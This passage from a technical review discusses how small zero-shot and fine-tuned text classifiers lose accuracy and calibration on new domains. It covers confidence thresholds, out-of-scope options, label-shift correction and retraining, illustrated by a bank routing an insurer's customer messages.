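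Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether task features, including the number of options, class balance and text length, predict how far Jev falls behind. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, though 15 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate one.

### Political texts and software comments

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven published political science studies with Jev, GPT-6 Luna (a low-cost OpenAI model) and Qwen3.8-27B. None of these three models is known to be small, but some of the models used in the published studies are.

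One task was to decide whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation. The task stayed the same while the tweets changed from one period to another.

| Model | Tweets from the 2021 sample | Tweets from January 2023 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.1% | 84.2% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.2% | 79.6% | 8.6 |
| Jev | 89.0% | 76.2% | 12.8 |

The later tweets were harder for people too. Two trained coders agreed on 93.9% of the first sample and 85.6% of the second, and the accuracy figures cover only the tweets on which they agreed. The added difficulty probably explains some of the drop for every model. It doesn't explain why Jev lost nearly twice as much as Luna, though the second sample has only 411 tweets. Two models that seem equally good on old messages can differ in accuracy on new ones, even when neither was trained on the old ones.

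Specialised training made the greatest difference on news about conflict. On 322 BBC articles, Jev had an F1 of 0.321 for conflict and Llama 3.1 had 0.322, while ConfliBERT, an encoder specialised in texts about political conflict, had 0.681. On reports of terrorist attacks, Jev did better than the prompted language models at choosing among nine types of attack, but worse than fine-tuned models. The request to Jev included only the names of the types, not the rules that the original coders had used.

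A small specialist model does not always perform best. On 945 tweets about two Supreme Court decisions, Jev's sentiment scores correlated at 0.740 with expert ratings, compared with 0.659 for a RoBERTa model trained on tweet sentiment and 0.789 for GPT-4. Jev's request included six labelled examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. The RoBERTa model had trained on tweets, but an opinion about a court ruling may differ from a tweet's general mood.

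Software developers' comments are difficult for similar reasons. Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, tested 18 models, including embedding models, entailment classifiers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on seven datasets that included code reviews, app reviews and questions about programming. With labels chosen by experts, the best embedding and generative models came close to fine-tuned encoders in macro F1. This is encouraging for anyone without labelled data, but three of the embedding models and GPT-3.5 Turbo are commercial services whose size is not public. The fine-tuned models also had little training data on some of the datasets, one of which contains 201 messages and another 341. Alfayez and Binkhonain cite earlier work on five similar datasets, in which small fine-tuned models did better than larger prompted ones when the training data was plentiful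 and balanced.

Many of the zero-shot errors came from disagreements between annotators and from polar facts, which describe something good or bad without expressing a feeling, such as "The program crashes when I open a second file." One annotator may label this negative because a crash is bad, and another may label it neutral because the writer is only reporting it. An insurer that wants to measure customer satisfaction has the same problem with "My claim took six weeks." Even a model that handled insurance vocabulary perfectly would need instructions on which label the insurer wants.

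### Decisions that need more than one pass

These models can also fail on familiar text. An entailment classifier or decision model computes its answer without writing out intermediate steps, so it has nowhere to keep their results. *What Can't Jev Decide?* tests which tasks this rules out, using Jev and 23 open configurations of similar models.

The main experiment uses artificial logs of people joining and leaving projects. One question is what happened to a given person on a given day, which can be answered from a single entry. Another is which projects the person belongs to at the end, which requires combining all of that person's entries. Both questions are about the same log, so the text is equally familiar in each case.

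Jev answered every question of the first kind correctly, in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. It also picked the right record from as many as 64 options. On the second kind, its accuracy began to fall once a person had two updates, and with 16 updates it was between 53% and 80%, depending on log length. Of 145 wrong answers, 134 gave the person's projects as of an earlier point, so Jev was usually missing the later updates. Telling it to think step by step made no difference, as expected, because it can't write out the steps.

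The researchers then changed the log to find the cause. The figures are for people with 16 updates.

| Log | Jev | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with other people's entries mixed in | 61% | 41% |
| Only this person's entries | 100% | 67% |
| This person's entries together at the end, after other people's | 64% | 29% |
| This person's entries together at the end, after unrelated essays | 99% | 67% |

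Jev can combine 16 updates when nothing similar surrounds them, so its problem is interference from other people's records. Kev-4B, an open decision model with 4 billion parameters, is also affected by this interference, but it got a third of the answers wrong even without any other records. The number of steps alone seems to limit a small model's accuracy.

Adding a one-line summary of the person's current projects solved the problem when the summary was right. When the summary omitted the latest update, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the cases where that answer was available. Its confidence was about as high for these errors as for correct answers, so it didn't help identify them. If the insurer's software puts "no open claim" at the top of a message from a customer who opened a claim this morning, a decision model that routes the message will probably treat it as if no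 claim were open.

Models do much better when they write out their reasoning. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 77% of the questions with several updates in one pass and 96% when it could reason first. It rejected 74% of outdated summaries without reasoning and 95% with it.

The researchers found a similar divide in 738 questions from existing benchmarks. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the questions that Qwen3.8-27B could solve in one pass. On the rest, Jev scored only 74%, and models with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 53% to 60%. These figures are weaker evidence than the logs, because questions that one model can't solve in a single pass may be hard for another for many reasons. But Jev's errors were concentrated in a set of questions about policies, dates and rules with several steps. Building the decision model on a network that had learned to reason did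 not help. Two versions of Kev-4B, one built on a network of this kind and one not, scored 87.2% and 87.4%.

Specialist vocabulary did not cause the same trouble. On questions about biomedical research and on banking77's customer messages, Jev came within about a point of the reasoning model. The comparison leaves out questions that the reasoning model usually got wrong, including 65 of the 300 banking messages. Jev also got most of the omitted questions wrong, nearly always with the same answer as the reasoning model. The researchers regard the labels on these questions as disputed. Some labels may follow a convention that the category names don't reveal and that longer reasoning would not uncover.

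The bank can use this to diagnose its small model's errors. It can give the insurance messages that the small model gets wrong to a larger model, both with and without reasoning before the answer. If the larger model gets them right without reasoning, the small model probably lacks knowledge or capacity. If the larger model gets them right only with reasoning, a single pass can't make the decision reliably, and the bank could divide it into simpler questions. If both models keep choosing the same queue and the insurer's staff choose another, the bank should check its label definitions.

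### Supplying knowledge with the labels

When a small model lacks knowledge of a domain, a larger one can supply some of it. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a large language model the list of labels once, before any messages arrive. Without using any labelled examples, the model writes a definition of each label, a list of keywords, and rules for telling apart labels that are easy to confuse.

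For the insurer, the keywords for "claims" might include "bumper", "write-off" and "courtesy car". A rule might assign questions about the cost of a policy to "premiums" and questions about money owed after an accident to "claims".

When a message arrives, the program first narrows down the labels. It ranks them by the similarity between the message and each definition, using an embedding model, and ranks them again by shared words and keywords. It then combines the two ranks of each label:

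*q*(label) = 1 / (*c* + rank by meaning) + *λ* / (*c* + rank by words)

Here *c* is a constant that reduces the advantage of first place, and *λ* sets the weight of the second ranking. Suppose *c* is 60 and *λ* is 1, and a customer writes that another driver hit their bumper and they need a courtesy car. If "roadside assistance" ranks first by meaning and fifth by words, its score is 1/61 + 1/65, or 0.0318. If "claims" ranks second by meaning and first by words, its score is 1/62 + 1/61, or 0.0325, so "claims" moves to the top.

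The program keeps the best few labels, finds the rules that distinguish between them, and selects those most relevant to the message. A small language model then receives the message, the remaining labels with their definitions, and the selected rules, and chooses a label. If the program has already dropped the right label, the small model can't choose it.

The amount of work the large model does depends on the number of labels, not the number of messages. With 77 labels there are 2,926 possible pairs, but the program can reuse the results indefinitely. If producing the results cost $10 and the bank sorted 100,000 messages, that would add a hundredth of a cent per message.

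Wu and colleagues tested the method on banking77, CLINC150, scientific abstracts in 143 research areas and books in 38 disciplines. It outperformed the other methods compared on all four datasets when Qwen3.5-4B made the final choice, and on three when Ministral-3-3B did. Including only a few relevant rules worked almost as well as including all of them.

The books are in several languages, which makes them one of the few tests of zero-shot classification outside English. The test set has only 179 books, so an accuracy score would have a margin of error of around six or seven points, and a combined score across languages can hide a poor result in one of them. Zero-shot systems also beat fine-tuned encoders on BRIGHTER, a multilingual collection, which gives some further reason for optimism. A bank could not use either result to determine how well a small model sorts insurance messages in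 Polish, for example.

With three queues, the bank can skip the retrieval step and put three definitions and three rules in every request, provided that its model doesn't classify by the label names instead, as Laya does. The large model also can supply only general facts about insurance. It can explain what a write-off is, but not that this insurer files claim payouts under "account", so an employee has to add that rule.

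## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and recovering accuracy

If the bank's model gave lower confidence scores when it misclassified insurance messages, staff could check the low-scoring messages and the model could sort the rest. But a model can also give high scores to wrong answers in a new domain, so the bank has to measure how reliable the scores are.

### Calibration error and confidence thresholds

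A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option it chooses. To measure calibration error, Iqbal and colleagues sort the answers into 15 groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose the model assigns 95% confidence to its answers on 60 messages and gets 48 right, and assigns 60% confidence to its answers on another 40 and gets 22 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

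A low calibration error doesn't make a model accurate. A model that was 60% confident about every message and right 60% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help staff decide which messages to check. On the 36 datasets of *General Decision Models* (2026), the small decision model Intern-Decision-0.8B had a calibration error of 6.4 points, close to Jev's 5.3. Its accuracy was only 47.7%, compared with 78.4% for Jev. Qwen3.5-4B was more accurate than the Intern model, at 61.4%, but its calibration error was 25.3 points.

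The bank therefore also needs the error rate above its confidence threshold *τ*:

error rate above *τ* = wrong answers with confidence ≥ *τ* / all answers with confidence ≥ *τ*

With a threshold of 0.9, the error rate in the example is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Coverage is the share of messages above the threshold, here 60%.

In Iqbal and colleagues' hate speech test, Jev reported confidence of at least 0.9 on 45.5% of the texts and classified 67.4% of those correctly. A company that acted on these answers automatically might expect at most one in ten to be wrong, but about one in three would be. DeBERTa, trained on the full training set, was right on 84.2% of the texts where its confidence was at least 0.9. Jev's calibration error was 27.9 points on hate speech but only 0.7 on CLINC150's everyday requests, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

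Jev also returns a confidence value separate from the top probability. Deußer and colleagues give its formula as (*Kp* − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options and *p* is the top probability. With three queues and a top probability of 0.90, the value is 0.85. The bank must use the same measure to set a threshold and to apply it.

### Confidence when the texts change

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence changes on new kinds of text. They trained two Qwen models on news topics, film reviews, questions about passages and science questions, and fitted a temperature on labelled texts from the same four datasets. They tested the models on other datasets without refitting anything.

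| Test texts | Options | Accuracy, 0.6B model | Calibration error, 0.6B | Accuracy, 4B model | Calibration error, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four familiar datasets | 2–5 | 78.5% | 1.8 | 91.4% | 3.8 |
| MMLU exam questions | 4 | 46.5% | 9.5 | 71.3% | 7.7 |
| Financial news on Twitter | 20 | 38.2% | 11.4 | 59.5% | 16.7 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 19.2% | 10.8 | 56.3% | 12.8 |

Both models were less well calibrated on all three new datasets. Even so, the training and the temperature together cut the average calibration error over nine shifted tests from 28.9 to 8.7 points for the smaller model and from 18.2 to 7.8 for the larger one.

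The new domain is only one reason for these drops. With 5 candidate intents instead of 77, the 0.6B model got 81.2% of the Banking77 messages right, so the long list caused many of its errors. The exam questions are also harder than most of the training tasks. Accuracy would probably fall less with the bank's three queues.

A stricter confidence threshold doesn't always help. On Banking77 and the financial tweets, even among the 5% of answers in which the 0.6B model was most confident, 30 to 60% were wrong.

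Saeed and colleagues also tried to set thresholds that would keep the error rate below 10%. They tested thresholds on labelled texts, from strict to lenient, and kept the last one for which a statistical upper limit on the error rate stayed below the target. For the bank, if the model classified 22 randomly chosen messages above the threshold and got them all right, this limit would be just under 10%, with 90% confidence. A limit of 5% would require 45 messages, all classified correctly.

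This guarantee covers only texts like those used for the check. With a threshold on the top probability, the 0.6B model's error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests on shifted data. A score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options reduced this to 5 tests, but the model then answered only 38% of the texts. The 27 tests are not independent, because they cover nine datasets, each repeated with three training runs.

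### When no offered option is correct

The insurer may receive messages that belong in none of the bank's three queues, but a softmax over the queues still divides all the probability among them. Iqbal and colleagues saw this effect when their automatic first step picked the wrong group of intents and so left the right answer off the list. The generative models, including the decision models built on them, still had an average confidence of 70 to 84%, while DeBERTa's was 42 to 51%.

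One solution is to add an explicit out-of-scope option, as Deußer and colleagues did for Jev on CLINC150. Jev assigned 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests to this option, and 94.1% of the requests it assigned there were out of scope.

Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, builds the empty answer into the model. ZeroPoint is a small encoder that gives each option a depth *a*, which is near zero when the option doesn't fit. The options and the empty answer then get these weights:

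weight of an option = exp(*a*/*T*) − 1

weight of the empty answer = exp(*b*)

Each probability is the weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The trained values are 0.258 for *T* and 4.52 for *b*. If billing has a depth of 1.5 and the other two queues have 0.037, the weights are about 334 for billing, 0.15 for each of the others and 92 for the empty answer. Billing gets a probability of 0.78 and the empty answer 0.22. If all three queues have a depth of 0.037, the empty answer gets more than 0.99, whereas an ordinary softmax would give each queue a third.

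Marín compared twelve systems on 900 requests and support tickets, half of which had no correct option on the list. The systems without a built-in empty answer got an extra option called "None of these". The last column shows how often a system chose an option with at least 0.9 confidence when none was correct.

| System | Correct decisions | Right option ranked first, if present | Confident choice when none was correct |
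|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPoint | 53.6% | 43.8% | 7.8% |
| Strands Decider 2B | 58.6% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| Clef-flash (9B) | 53.3% | 56.2% | 5.8% |
| Laya | 49.9% | 55.6% | 4.9% |
| Entailment classifier (DeBERTa-v3-base) | 20.7% | 41.3% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3% | – | 0.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9% | – | 26.0% |

These are poor results. A program that always chose the empty answer would be correct 50% of the time, though useless for sorting. Strands Decider avoided confident mistakes partly because it was rarely confident. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to only 37% of its correct answers, compared with 66% for ZeroPoint.

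Most of the confident mistakes came from tickets whose correct queue Marín had removed from the list. ZeroPoint made confident mistakes on 18.7% of these tickets, the entailment classifier on 38.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 66.0%. ZeroPoint made none on film reviews and newsgroup posts, which were unrelated to the queues. The bank's situation resembles the harder case of the tickets with a missing queue, because a question about a claim payout is similar enough to a billing question to seem to belong in the billing queue.

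The training data seems to matter more than ZeroPoint's formula. Marín kept the encoder fixed and trained different output layers on it. With a learned "none" class, the share of correct decisions was almost exactly the same as with the fixed zero. With a softmax trained only on examples that had a correct option, it was 8.6 points lower, even with a fitted threshold. A bank that trains its own model should therefore include messages that belong in no queue, as well as ordinary messages with the correct queue removed from the options.

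### Noticing a change in the incoming messages

A model's confidence on one message may not reveal a change in the incoming texts, but the change can still show up over many messages. Saeed and colleagues compared several automatic alarms. One measures how far each new text's vector lies from its nearest neighbours among familiar texts, adds up the amounts by which these distances exceed normal, and goes off when the total passes a limit. When every incoming text came from a new domain, this alarm went off in 97 to 98% of simulated streams, after about 12 texts.

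The same alarm almost never noticed a change in class frequencies, because each text still looked familiar. A chi-squared test on the predicted labels did, in 95 to 99% of streams and after about 36 texts. Suppose the model normally labels 5 of every 50 messages as complaints and now labels 20 that way:

χ² = (20 − 5)²/5 + (30 − 45)²/45 = 50

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of such comparisons, so a value of 50 is very strong evidence of a change. An alarm that checks every new window needs a higher limit, but even with a higher limit, the test raised false alarms in 6 to 10% of unchanged streams.

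Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm helped only partly. On exam questions, the share of streams in which the error rate exceeded 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the 0.6B model, but only from 100% to 84% for the 4B model.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

Suppose complaints normally make up 10% of the bank's messages and rise to 40% after an outage. If the texts within each class stay alike, the bank can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. It multiplies each probability by the new frequency of the class, *q*, divided by the old one, *π*, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

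p_new(*y* | *x*) = p(*y* | *x*) × *q*(*y*)/*π*(*y*) / Σ_k p(*k* | *x*) × *q*(*k*)/*π*(*k*)

A message with a probability of 0.6 for "complaint" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.4/0.1 = 2.4 for that class and 0.4 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.27 for the rest. Dividing 2.4 by the sum of the weights, 2.67, gives a corrected probability of 0.9. The same wording is now more likely to come from a complaint because complaints make up 40% of messages instead of 10%.

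The bank usually doesn't know the new frequencies. In 2002 Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating them from unlabelled messages using expectation–maximisation (EM). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps. The program starts from the old frequencies, corrects every message's probabilities, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate. It then repeats the correction with each new estimate until the numbers stop changing.

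Suppose the model gives four messages a complaint probability of 0.6 and six others 0.02. The average is 0.25, so the estimated share of complaints rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Correcting the original probabilities with this new estimate raises their average to 0.36. Repeating the correction with each new average raises it to 0.41, and it eventually settles at 0.44. Ten messages would give only a rough estimate, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method assumes the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

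A trained classifier's old label frequencies are those of its training set. A zero-shot model has no training set for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues average its predictions over ordinary unlabelled texts and call the result its implicit prior. This prior can differ widely from the real frequencies. On financial news, Jev's average probability for "neutral" was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the texts were neutral.

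The correction still has to start from the 41.0%. Starting from the true 59.5% would make Jev's ordinary bias look like a fall in neutral news, even when nothing had changed. Across simulated shifts on this dataset, Jev's calibration error averaged 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 when the correction started from the implicit prior, and 17.2 when it started from the true frequencies.

Iqbal and colleagues simulated these shifts by drawing new class frequencies at random and resampling the test texts to match. On their first 50 shifts, Jev's calibration error on financial news grew by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, the difference fell to 0.4 points, and it was at most one point on any of the five datasets. Zero-shot use therefore didn't make Jev much more fragile on average. Single shifts could still be very damaging, and one on hate speech raised Jev's error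 rate above its threshold by 22 points.

Labelled texts helped far more than EM, the label-free correction. After the class frequencies changed, Jev's average calibration error on hate speech was 27.1 points. EM alone lowered it to 25.4. Fitting a temperature and one adjustment per class on labelled texts, then applying EM, lowered it to 7.1. Most of that gain came from repairing errors that existed before the frequencies changed. The labelled set contained 1,921 texts, far more than the bank has.

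Neither method can raise a probability of exactly zero. Jev gave the right label a probability of zero on 0.4 to 7% of texts, depending on the dataset. The simulations also changed only the frequencies. After a real outage, customers would describe problems that the model had never seen, and the purchase of an insurer would change the texts even more.

### Labelling some target texts

When the texts themselves have changed, the most direct remedy is to label some of them and continue training. Saeed and colleagues did this in four rounds with models they had already trained on four familiar datasets. They trained each model on 300 labelled texts from Banking77, then another 300 familiar texts as a control, then 300 financial tweets, and finally 300 requests from CLINC150 with 15 intents and a "none of the above" option. The table shows accuracy before the first round and after the last, using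 ordinary fine-tuning of a LoRA adapter.

| Target | 0.6B model, before | 0.6B, after | 4B model, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 19.2% | 42.7% | 56.3% | 66.9% |
| Financial tweets | 38.2% | 60.5% | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| CLINC150 requests | 71.5% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 95.8% |

The before and after scores come from test samples of different sizes, so the gains are approximate. Gains of 10 to 24 points are still large for a few hundred labels. On Banking77, 300 messages works out to only about four per intent.

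In a separate test on the 0.6B model, 150 labelled Banking77 messages raised accuracy from 18.2% to 39.8%, and 300 raised it to 46.8%. With 75, the program rejected the new version because its accuracy on held-out messages was not clearly higher. This check can also reject real improvements. On the 4B model, it rejected gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points on the financial tweets because 80 test texts were too few to confirm them.

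Labels from the target domain can also teach a model when to reject every option. After training on 100 labelled tickets, ZeroPoint ranked the right queue first 36.0% of the time, up from 24.3%, and its rate of confident mistakes on tickets whose right queue was missing from the options fell from 19.3% to 6.7%. With 1,000 tickets, the figures were 39.7% and zero. However, after training on 100 tickets, its rate of confident mistakes on unrelated texts rose from 0.3% to 2.7%. Marín avoided this increase by training only the last four of the encoder's twelve layers, on 300 or more tickets.

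### Keeping the old domain

The bank's model still has to sort banking messages after training on insurance ones. Training on new texts can erase what a model learned from old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Saeed and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the familiar datasets only slightly, from 78.5% to 76.9% for the 0.6B model and from 91.4% to 89.2% for the 4B model.

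A common precaution is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. Saeed and colleagues combined it with a penalty for changing the model's earlier predictions and with the safeguard described above. On the 0.6B model, the full method averaged 70.5% over the old and new datasets, compared with 66.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 65.7% for the same method without replay. On the 4B model, the full method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because it had rejected gains.

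Duong, Tran and Tran (2026), in *ICARE*, address a harder version of the problem, in which each new domain brings its own labels. Their encoder learned sentiment, then encyclopedia topics, news topics and question topics, and had to remember all 20 classes. ICARE keeps a set of old examples equal to 5% of the new training set, chosen so that their average vector stays close to the average for their class. It also trains the new model to match the old model's probabilities:

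*L* = *λ* *L*(new labels) + (1 − *λ*) *L*(difference from old model), with *λ* = 0.5

The full method averaged 87.6% over all classes, compared with 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the newest classes, it averaged 80.8%, compared with 67.5%. Each score is an average of only two runs. Oddly, when the researchers chose the stored examples at random, the average over all classes fell to 72.0%, lower than fine-tuning with no stored examples.

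ICARE needs labels in every new domain, so it doesn't show how to carry three existing queues over to unlabelled insurance messages. ICARE would suit the bank better if the insurer brought new queues, such as "claims" and "roadside assistance".

### Training on several source domains

Training on several domains can make a model rely less on cues that work in only one of them. If the bank adds messages from a mortgage lender whose customers mention the app in every kind of request, "app" predicts the technical queue less strongly. The procedure is ordinary fine-tuning on the combined examples, ideally with similar numbers from each domain so that the largest doesn't dominate.

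The added domains have to be relevant. Training on Saeed and colleagues' four datasets raised the 0.6B model's average accuracy over the nine shifted tests from 57.5% to 64.2% but left the 4B model's unchanged at about 80%. The 0.6B model's accuracy on Banking77 also stayed the same, at about 20%. Li and Wagle, who had developed the training method, reported 55 to 60% on Banking77 with the same model and a training mixture that included data on customer intents. Messages from another company's help desk would probably help the bank more than a much larger collection of film reviews.

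### Using unlabelled target texts

The insurer may have 100,000 old, unlabelled messages. These can be used for further pretraining, in which the encoder practises predicting hidden words in the insurer's messages. The bank then fine-tunes the encoder on its labelled banking messages. If the encoder has learned that "write-off" appears near "bumper" and "collision", it may represent accident reports better, even without any queue labels. In the *UDALM* experiments on Amazon reviews, BERT made the fewest errors in the target domain when it kept predicting hidden words in target reviews while it learned from labelled source reviews. But further pretraining can't teach the encoder that the insurer files payouts under "account".

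A larger model can instead label the unlabelled messages for a small model to train on. The small model can learn from the chosen labels alone or from the full probabilities *t*, with this loss for each message:

*L* = −Σ_k *t_k* log *p_k*

If the larger model gives billing 0.7 and account 0.3, the loss is lowest when the small model gives the same probabilities. PET's final step is similar, but its unlabelled texts came from the same domain as the labelled ones, so its scores don't measure how much accuracy the method recovers after a change of domain.

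The larger model's scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many messages, but the small model will learn any consistent ones, such as sending every payout message to billing. Keeping only the confident labels does not reliably remove mistakes. If Jev had labelled the hate-speech texts and the developer had kept every label with at least 0.9 confidence, about a third of the training labels would have been wrong. Bank staff should check a random sample of the labels before the bank trains the small model on the rest.

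### Averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

If fine-tuning has made a model rely too much on banking cues, the bank can move its weights part of the way back:

*W*(mixed) = (1 − *a*) *W*(zero-shot) + *a* *W*(fine-tuned)

With a LoRA adapter, this only requires multiplying the adapter's contribution by *a*. The mixed model is no slower than the original, and the bank can try several values of *a* without further training. The method needs a model that could already classify before fine-tuning, such as an entailment classifier or a generative model with lettered options. A new classification head has no zero-shot weights to mix with the fine-tuned ones.

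Suppose that, in the earlier example with two cues, the zero-shot model gives a weight of 1.4 to the description of a fault and none to the word "app", and fine-tuning adds a weight of 2.9 for "app". With *a* at 0.4, the weight for "app" falls to 1.2, so the fault cue determines the label whenever the two conflict. Accuracy rises from 40% to 80% on insurance messages and falls from 95% to 80% on banking ones. With *a* at 0.5, the weight for "app" is still slightly above 1.4, so accuracy stays at 40% and 95%. A real model uses many cues, so its accuracy would change more gradually, but the bank would still need some labelled insurance messages to choose *a*.

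In the closest measured result for small text models, Utama and colleagues penalised weight changes during training, which recovered part of the accuracy lost on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap.

### Passing uncertain messages to a larger model or a person

The bank can also leave the small model as it is and pass its least confident answers to someone or something more accurate. If the small model keeps a share *c* of the messages with error rate *r*, and the fallback gets a share *A* of the others right, then

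overall accuracy = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*A*

In Iqbal and colleagues' test, Jev classified 74.4% of financial news items correctly. When a confidence threshold kept about 80% of its answers, 20.5% of those were wrong. If people labelled the other 20% perfectly, overall accuracy would rise to 0.8 × 0.795 + 0.2 = 84%. At the same coverage, 7.9% of the trained DeBERTa's answers were wrong, so the same amount of human work would bring it to about 94%. Having people label the doubtful items doesn't make up for a weaker model, because they never see its confident mistakes.

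A larger fallback model is useful only if it does better than the small model on the messages it receives. Jev was right on only about 54% of the financial texts below the threshold, so even a modest model might improve on it there. On Marín's everyday requests and tickets, Claude Opus 5.5 made the correct decision 92.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for ZeroPoint. On tickets whose queue was missing from half the lists, Claude Opus 5.5 was correct 18.7% of the time and ZeroPoint 22.3%, so passing those tickets on would not improve accuracy. Tang and Zheng also warn that a fallback model may repeat the small model's confident errors.

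They recommend comparing such a system with a cheap language model that passes on its own doubtful cases. If the fallback is a person, an evaluation should also state how many cases people have to review, which can be a large number in a new domain. With a target error rate of 10%, Saeed and colleagues' 4B model answered about 56% of shifted texts using its more cautious score, leaving about 44% for review. At first, the bank would need enough staff to handle all the insurer's messages, and it could use their labels to retrain the model.

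### Testing with a whole domain held out

The bank can estimate some of these losses in accuracy before it buys anything. Suppose its messages come from four departments: cards, loans, mortgages and savings. It trains the model on three, tests it on the fourth, and repeats until each department has been the test set once. A random split would put card messages in both the training and test sets, so learning how card customers write would raise the model's score.

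The bank must not use the held-out department's messages for any decision, including the choice of learning rate, temperature and confidence threshold. Otherwise the test shows how well the model works after someone has adjusted it to the new domain. The bank should look at the worst of the four results as well as the average, and at the error rate above the threshold as well as accuracy. It should also test the zero-shot model on the same messages, since training may have made the model worse on them.

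Geuter and colleagues held out seven datasets when they trained their decision models. On the six with a single right answer per question, Qwen3.5-4B, with no decision training, had an average calibration error of 9.4 points, and Gemma 4 12B had 8.0. Saeed and colleagues kept all customer intents out of training, which had a larger effect. If they had included such data, they might have reported about the same 55 to 60% on Banking77 as Li and Wagle and concluded that the model coped well with bank messages. Their reported 20% is a better forecast for a company whose messages resemble nothing in the training data.

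Testing on a held-out department will probably underestimate the loss of accuracy on the insurer's accident reports. Card and loan customers write to the same bank through the same web form, whereas call-centre staff type up the accident reports.
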